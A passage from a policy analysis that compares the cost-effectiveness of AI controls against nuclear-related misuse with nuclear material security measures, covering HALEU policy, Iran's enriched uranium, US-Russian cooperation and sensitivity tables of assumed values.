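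Since the article appeared, US policy has focused on producing more HALEU. Trump's 2025 order called for a plan to expand enrichment of LEU, HALEU and HEU. NNSA has promised 11.7 tons of HALEU and expects to have made more than 7 tons available by the end of fiscal 2027. Some of this comes from diluting HEU, which reduces the risk of theft, but new enrichment plants would add to the world's supply. In November 2026, the Swedish company Blykalla signed a contract for HALEU from a plant that Urenco, a European enrichment company, plans to open in England in 2031. The companies did not disclose the enrichment level (Patel, 2026, *Blykalla Secures World’s First HALEU Enrichment Contract for a Commercial Lead-Cooled Reactor*), so outsiders cannot tell whether the fuel would exceed the proposed limit.

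A rough estimate of the risk depends on the probability that a terrorist group could use HALEU and the number of sites that would hold enough of it. Suppose that probability is 10%, and that 20 new sites would each add 0.05% to the world's chance of a successful theft if HALEU were usable. The expected increase in M is then 0.1%, an expected loss of $3.1 million a year in Bunn's optimistic case. Ten weapons experts could study the question for six months for about $2.5 million, at the earlier figure of $500,000 per expert per year. The review would be worth its cost only if regulators acted on it.

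The NRC can set security rules for American sites, and governments that export reactors or fuel can attach conditions to their sales. Lowering the limit later would cost more, because companies are designing reactors and enrichment plants around today's rules.

### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to an IAEA estimate reported in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. This is about 29 times what NNSA plans to deal with in fiscal 2027. The stock contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten devices by the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each.

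Before the new war began in February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of Iran's enriched uranium had survived the 2025 strikes, and diplomats said much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency had already reported that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stock (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). Nuclear sites were hit again during the war (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

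IAEA inspectors still have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. Iran has also declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

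These governments mainly worry that Iran will build its own bomb, which is a separate risk from theft. Iran's leaders have good reason to guard material that gives them bargaining power, and a collapsed or sealed tunnel may keep outsiders away better than a fence. But war can kill guards, interrupt the chain of command and lead officials to move material in a hurry. Each move gives more people a chance to learn where it is. An insider would need to take only about a tenth of the stock to have enough for one device by the IAEA's measure.

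Inspectors' records can normally help reveal a theft. But if inspectors returned now and found 400 kilograms, they might not be able to tell whether Iran had hidden the rest, the bombing had scattered it, or someone had stolen it. Telling these possibilities apart becomes harder the longer inspectors stay away.

Analysts could estimate the theft risk by multiplying the yearly chance that Iran loses control of part of the stock by the chance that a terrorist group then gets enough for a bomb. If those chances were 2% and 5%, a group would obtain Iranian material about once in 1,000 years. With Bunn's 2006 values, groups obtain material from all sources about once every eight years (0.12 times a year), so Iran's stock would add about 0.8% to the risk. Iran's share would be much larger if thefts elsewhere are much rarer than those values imply.

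Physically removing the uranium might not be very expensive. Project Sapphire moved more HEU than this for roughly $25 million in compensation. Alternatively, Iran could dilute its stock with natural uranium to make about six tons of material at 5%, the enrichment of ordinary reactor fuel. Digging the uranium out of damaged tunnels would add to the cost of either option, but Iran's demands in return, such as relief from sanctions or guarantees against another attack, would matter more. The United States and Iran would have to agree on those terms. The IAEA can only ask for access and report that it has not received it.

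### Russia

Russia has roughly 680 tons of HEU, more than half of the world's total, and about 190 tons of separated plutonium, far more than any removal programme could handle. But under a political agreement, Russia diluted 500 tons of HEU from its weapons between 1993 and 2013 and sold the resulting fuel for use in American power plants. That was 68 times as much material as NNSA has removed from other countries since 1996, and electricity companies covered much of the cost because they needed the fuel anyway.

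Most US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Congress restricted spending on such work in Russia, and Moscow stopped most joint work at its sites. In 2016, President Putin suspended an agreement under which each country was to dispose of 34 tons of weapons plutonium, and in October 2025 he signed a law withdrawing from it. By then, President Trump had halted most American dilution of plutonium. Neither country now has a working programme to dispose of its plutonium under the agreement.

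Limited contact could let American and Russian specialists compare ways of detecting insider theft, train inspectors and discuss lost or seized material. It would not bring back large American-funded upgrades, which Russia can afford itself. The two countries could also cooperate on HEU in other countries. Belarus, for example, agreed in 2010 to give up its HEU but suspended the plan the following year in response to American sanctions. Russia would be a natural destination for that material.

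The direct cost would be small, about $5 million a year for ten full-time specialists at the rate used earlier. Political opposition could be a much bigger obstacle than the money while the war in Ukraine continues, because critics might see the meetings as a reward for Russia. The White House and the Kremlin would both have to approve the meetings, and Congress might need to relax its spending restrictions.

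Suppose Russian sites account for 20% of the world's chance of a successful theft. If exchanges made theft there 2% less likely and half the prevented risk moved elsewhere, M would fall by 0.2%. That reduction would be worth about $6.2 million a year in Bunn's optimistic case, slightly more than the specialists would cost. The 20% is a guess, but even a few visits could help show whether Russia deserves more or less attention.

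### What an hour of senior attention could achieve

The value of an hour of a minister's or senior White House official's time depends on how much it raises the chance of a decision and how much that decision would reduce the risk. In the middle case for AI controls, unrestricted models would raise the risk by 10%, and controls would prevent 10% of that increase. If a new rule required every large developer to have nuclear safeguards, and this raised the share prevented to 15%, the rule would prevent an additional loss of 0.5% of L, the expected annual loss without AI.

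The table compares that rule with two decisions about nuclear material. The hours and changes in probability are invented. The last column is the expected reduction in risk from 1,000 hours of work at the same rate.

| Decision | Reduction in risk if it happens | Hours of senior time | Rise in its chance of happening | Expected reduction per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safeguard rule | 0.5% | 100 | 10 percentage points | 0.5% |
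| Reversing the US plutonium plan | 0.5% | 100 | 10 percentage points | 0.5% |
| Removing Iran's HEU | 0.8% | 1,000 | 5 percentage points | 0.04% |

Removing Iran's highly enriched uranium would reduce the risk the most, but an hour spent on it achieves less than a tenth as much as an hour spent on the AI rule, because a hostile government has to agree. The plutonium plan and the AI rule rank equally because both estimates use the same assumptions, and either could rank higher if it had more political support than the other.

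Iran looks better if the official has a narrower aim. Governments already spend a great deal of time on its nuclear programme, so an official worried about theft does not have to start a negotiation. Suppose ten hours of work raised the chance of an agreement requiring inspectors to count and seal the HEU before removal began by 5 percentage points. If early counting and sealing cut the risk of theft from the stock by a quarter, the overall risk would fall by 0.2%. The expected reduction from the ten hours would therefore be 0.01%, or 1% per 1,000 hours. That is twice the figure for the AI rule, though only a few such hours would be available.

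Timing also matters. Congress could pass an AI rule next year with about the same effort as this year, although the rule could lose much of its value within months if open-weight models caught up. Once a company has received plutonium and built a plant to process it, however, reversing the transfer would mean compensating the company and moving the material again.

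## What does the comparison show when numbers are put in?

Suppose a funder can spend $25 million a year on either AI information controls or material security. The controls would prevent a share, s, of AI's uplift, u. Material security would cut M, a group's chance of obtaining material, by a proportion, m. Because the expected annual loss, L, is the same in both cases, the controls reduce risk more, to a first approximation, if s × u is greater than m.

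### The inputs

In the table, "measured" means someone recorded the figure, "estimated" means it follows from related data, and "assumed" means it is a judgement.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading one building's security | $8.6 million | Measured average of $4.3 million up to 2006; doubling for inflation assumed |
| Upkeep per building | $600,000 a year | Estimated at $300,000 from planned budgets; doubling assumed |
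| Each building's share of the world's theft risk | 0.1% | Assumed |
| Effect of an upgrade | Halves the danger there, but half of the prevented risk moves elsewhere | Assumed |
| AI controls at five developers | $25 million a year | Assumed; the estimated range is $13 million to $130 million |
| Uplift, u | 2% or 10% | Assumed |
| Share of uplift prevented, s | 5%, 10% or 30% | Assumed |
| Interest rate | 5% | Assumed |

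The cost of past upgrades is the only value here that comes directly from records. At these values, an upgraded building costs the equivalent of $1.03 million a year, so $25 million a year pays for 24. Each upgrade cuts M by 0.025%, and all 24 cut it by 0.6%. The owners of 24 such buildings would have to agree to the work.

### Two cases

The first case sets u at 10% and s at 30%, which favours the controls. The controls would prevent 30% of the uplift if, for example, 80% of groups first used a controlled model, the controls blocked 75% of the dangerous help, and half of the blocked groups found no substitute. The controls would then remove 3% of the risk. Upgrades would need to cover 120 buildings to remove the same amount, at a cost of about $124 million a year.

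The 3% threshold is slightly too high. If a material programme replaced the controls, it would act on a risk that AI had already raised by 10%, so it would need to cut M by only 2.7% to match the controls. This difference is too small to matter when the inputs are so uncertain.

In the second case, u is 2% and s is 5%, so the controls remove only 0.1% of the risk. Upgrading four buildings would remove the same amount for about $4 million a year, and spending the full $25 million on upgrades would remove six times as much risk as the controls.

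When u and s are both 10%, the middle values estimated earlier, the controls remove slightly more of the risk (1%) than the upgrades do (0.6%).

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how much of a year's expected loss each option would save. Every row changes one assumption from the starting values.

| Assumption changed | Controls: u 10%, s 30% | Controls: u 10%, s 10% | Controls: u 2%, s 5% | Same money on material |
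|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Open-weight models catch up | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| AI also raises attempts by 5% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| All 24 buildings are well guarded | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Five of the 24 are very weak | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Controls cost a tenth as much | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Upgrades last one year | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
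| Upgrades last thirty years | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones, more of the blocked groups would find a substitute. In the table, the share that finds none (s) is assumed to fall by two thirds, for instance from 30% to 10%. At the middle values, that is enough for the upgrades to reduce risk more per dollar than the controls. In the case most favourable to the controls, the controls would stay ahead until s had fallen from 30% to 6%.

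AI could also increase the number of attempts. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of catastrophic terrorist attacks attempted and the share that succeed, because AI gives a lone planner adaptable guidance without the danger of confiding in anyone. But they cover catastrophic terrorism in general, and warn that they judge only the direction of a change, not its size. The 5% in the table is therefore an assumption, as is the idea that the controls would prevent the same share of the extra attempts as of AI's other effects. Including the extra attempts matters most when the original uplift is small, because it more than triples a u of 2%. Even then, the controls would do less good than the upgrades.

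The choice of sites matters more. A well-guarded building in the table accounts for 0.01% of the world's theft risk and a very weak one for 1%, so upgrading the weak one reduces the risk a hundred times as much for the same money. Bunn argues that such large differences are to be expected because security within a country tends to cluster around what its rules require, and without binding global rules, standards differ greatly between countries. The same group may have almost no chance against most of the world's sites but a good chance against those in one or two countries. A government that expects thieves to strike elsewhere also gains little from paying for better guards.

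With five very weak buildings on the list, the upgrades beat the controls at the middle values. For the upgrades to beat controls that remove 3% of the risk, 11 of the 24 buildings would have to be very weak. Those 11 would account for 11% of the world's theft risk, and there may not be that many very weak buildings left whose owners would accept help.

The controls look much more cost-effective if developers can add them to a system they already run against biological, chemical and cyber misuse. If that cuts their cost to $2.5 million a year, they should be compared with $2.5 million of upgrades, which would cut M by only 0.06%. The controls would then reduce risk more than the upgrades in all three cases. However, $2.5 million is $500,000 for each of the five developers, well below the low estimate of $2.6 million, and would leave little for testing by nuclear experts. When u is 2% and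 s is 5%, the controls reduce risk more per dollar only if they cost less than about $4 million a year in total.

A given budget protects far fewer buildings if the upgrades fail early. The starting values assume that an upgrade works indefinitely as long as someone pays for its upkeep. If crews had to replace everything after thirty years, $25 million a year would still cover about 22 buildings. If the host country ended cooperation after one year, the $8.6 million spent on each building would have bought only one year of protection, and the same budget would cover fewer than three buildings.

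Counting benefits over many years favors removing material. Suppose the removal described earlier, from a site with 1% of the world's theft risk, required a single payment of $25 million and cut M by 0.5%. If the benefit lasted only one year, a year of AI controls at the middle values would do twice as much good. Over thirty years, discounted at 5%, the removal would save 7.7% of a year's expected loss. After a little more than seven years, it would have done more good than a year of controls that remove 3% of the risk.

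### Where the ranking flips

At the starting values, the two options reduce risk equally per dollar when s × u is 0.6%. If u is 10%, the controls have to prevent 6% of it to match the upgrades, and if u is 2%, they have to prevent 30%. If u is 1%, they would have to prevent 60%, which is more than the high estimate of 50%, so the upgrades reduce risk more per dollar.

At the middle values, the controls reduce more risk per dollar than the upgrades, but this lead is fragile. The two would be equal if the average building accounted for 0.17% of the world's theft risk instead of 0.1%, and nobody knows that share precisely enough to distinguish between those figures.

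Better information about u could therefore be worth paying for. Suppose s is 10% and u is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The controls would then remove either 0.2% or 1% of the risk, for an average of 0.6%, the same as the upgrades. A funder who learned the true value first could choose the controls if u was 10% and the upgrades if it was 2%, which would remove 0.8% on average. The extra 0.2% is what $8 million a year of upgrades would remove. A large uplift trial is estimated to cost less, at $5 million, but a real trial would leave some uncertainty about u, and its results would help only if the funder was willing to move the money.

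The option that reduces more risk per dollar may still cost more than it saves. Bunn calculated that a 1% chance of an attack per decade, the estimate some analysts favoured, means an expected loss of $4 billion a year. At that level of risk, the upgrades would save $24 million a year, slightly less than they cost. The controls would save $120 million, $40 million or $4 million a year, depending on the case.

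### The first dollar and the next

A funder can split the $25 million between the options. Suppose the first $5 million for AI controls pays for adding nuclear examples to refusal training and existing classifiers, and prevents 7% of a 10% uplift. Suppose also that the other $20 million would pay for separate classifiers, more experts and larger tests, and would raise the share prevented to 10%.

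| Spending | Risk removed | Risk removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $5 million on AI controls | 0.7% | 0.14% |
| Next $20 million on AI controls | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| $25 million on ordinary upgrades | 0.6% | 0.024% |

Only the first $5 million spent on the controls removes more risk per dollar than the upgrades. That early gain raises the controls' average over the full $25 million to 0.04% of the risk per million dollars, which is higher than the upgrades' average. Spending $5 million on the controls and the remaining $20 million on upgrades to ordinary buildings would remove about 1.2% of the risk, more than either option alone. A basic safeguard can therefore be worth funding even if tightening it further is not.

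The same is true of material security. Upgrading a very weak building cuts M by 0.25% for about $1 million a year, which beats even the basic AI safeguard. Once the weakest buildings are secure, the next upgrade does a tenth as much good or less. Similarly, Mueller and Stewart think the United States probably overspent on counterterrorism in total after 2001, but they consider the hardened cockpit doors on airliners cost-effective.

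### Published rankings and forecasts

Expert opinion could in principle replace some of the assumed values. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), US Senator Richard Lugar asked 85 specialists which nonproliferation goal deserved the highest priority. The most common answer, given by 27, was securing and dismantling weapons and materials, mainly in the former Soviet Union. The next most common were ending the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea (14) and controlling fissile material worldwide (nine).

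That result supports putting material ahead of information less clearly than it appears to, because the top category also included finding work for former weapons scientists, whose knowledge terrorists might buy, and gaining access to Russian biological laboratories. When Lugar asked which risks people most underrated, several specialists named scientists selling their expertise. He also asked about importance rather than value for money, and did so before the United States had finished most of its upgrades in Russia.

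The National Academies call moving weapons and material to fewer sites one of the most effective ways to reduce the risk of theft. This judgement supports spending on removal, but it does not compare preventing theft with restricting information.

Bunn's estimates for upgrades were much more optimistic than the starting values here. His example programme cut M by about 45%, and he thought that modest spending on a few of the most vulnerable facilities might do even better. If $25 million a year could still buy even a tenth of that effect, it would cut M by 4.5%, more than the controls do in every case except one. In that case, the controls cut M by 4.7% because AI also raises the number of attempts. But Bunn was writing in 2006, and governments have since cleared or improved many of the sites he was worried about.

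In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. Those figures cannot replace L, because a single terrorist bomb would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people.

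The participants also estimated how much two policies would reduce the risk, and how much $500 million would raise the chance that governments adopted them. One policy was a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states, and the other was a set of reviews to find and fix ways a country might use nuclear weapons by accident. At 5% interest, $500 million is equivalent to $25 million a year, the sum used in this comparison. Multiplying the rise in the chance of adoption by the policy's effect gives the expected reduction in risk.

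| Policy and group | Rise in chance of adoption | Effect if adopted | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications network, experts | 15% to 25% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Communications network, superforecasters | 10% to 18% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Safety reviews, experts | 15% to 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Safety reviews, superforecasters | 7% to 10% | 10% | 0.3% |

These results are approximate because they multiply median answers that may come from different people. They fall in the same range as most of the results for AI controls and upgrades, but that isn't evidence that either set is right. On the safety reviews, the experts' answers imply a benefit ten times as large as the superforecasters' answers do, although both groups considered the same policy and the same sum. Specialists asked to estimate m, s and u directly could easily disagree as much.

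Some published values would change L but not the ranking. In the smuggling exercise run by Gupta and colleagues, technical graders gave AI-assisted plans an 8% chance of delivering the material. Using 8% for M instead of Bunn's 20% lowers the annual risk from 3.4% to 1.3% and reduces the value of both the upgrades and the controls by the same proportion.

In 2002, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema used a model to rank countermeasures against terrorism, but warned readers not to rely on the ranking. In a passage that Downes and Hobbs quote, they explain that they used "fictitious numbers" and that their framework for reasoning mattered more than the ranking.

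### What the calculation leaves out

L covers only terrorism, so the results leave out any delay that AI controls might cause to states that want nuclear weapons. When u is 2% and s is 5%, the controls would match the upgrades only if that delay were worth five times as much as the controls' benefit against terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the danger from states separately. It assumes that a state tries to break out and build a bomb once every twenty years on average, and that detection technology improves in the third and seventh years. The comparison here holds everything constant over time, so it cannot show whether the advantage is shifting toward attackers or defenders.

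Terrorists may also adapt. The calculation already assumes that half of the risk an upgrade removes from one site moves to others, but Bunn pointed out that a group might also respond by recruiting more people, buying better weapons and planning more carefully. If that halved an upgrade's effect, $25 million a year would cut M by only 0.3%. Some groups might switch from a nuclear bomb to a biological or chemical weapon, which would make both AI restrictions and security upgrades less valuable than they look. AI controls that also covered those weapons would prevent some of that harm.

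Downes and Hobbs consider it a basic flaw that such models require an analyst to put in the probability that terrorists will choose a particular route, since that choice depends on the defences the analyst is trying to evaluate. They cite a US National Research Council panel, which reviewed a similar model of bioterrorism and concluded that terrorists' choices should be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs. Both m and s have this problem, since each depends on what a group does after a guard or a chatbot stops it.

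Multiplying average chances also ignores that a group good at stealing material is probably better than most at building a device. Suppose two groups make the same number of attempts. The skilled group has a 35% chance of obtaining material and a 70% chance of turning it into a device, while the unskilled group's chances are 5% and 10%. The averages are Bunn's 20% and 40%, which multiply to 8%. But the skilled group completes both steps 24.5% of the time and the unskilled group 0.5%, so the average chance of completing both is actually 12.5%.

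Suppose AI triples the unskilled group's chance of making a device, from 10% to 30%. The average chance rises from 40% to 50%, a 25% increase, but the overall risk rises by only 4% because the unskilled group so rarely obtains material. If AI instead raised the skilled group's chance from 70% to 80%, the average would rise by half as much, but the overall risk would rise by 14%.

This affects how useful existing trials are for estimating u. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with much relevant training, reasoning that they could already plan an attack without a model's help. That makes sense for a developer deciding whether its model creates new attackers. But if skilled groups account for most of the risk, a small improvement in their chances could matter more than a large one for novices. A trial in which trained engineers and machinists worked on harmless substitute tasks would give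 a better estimate of u for this comparison.
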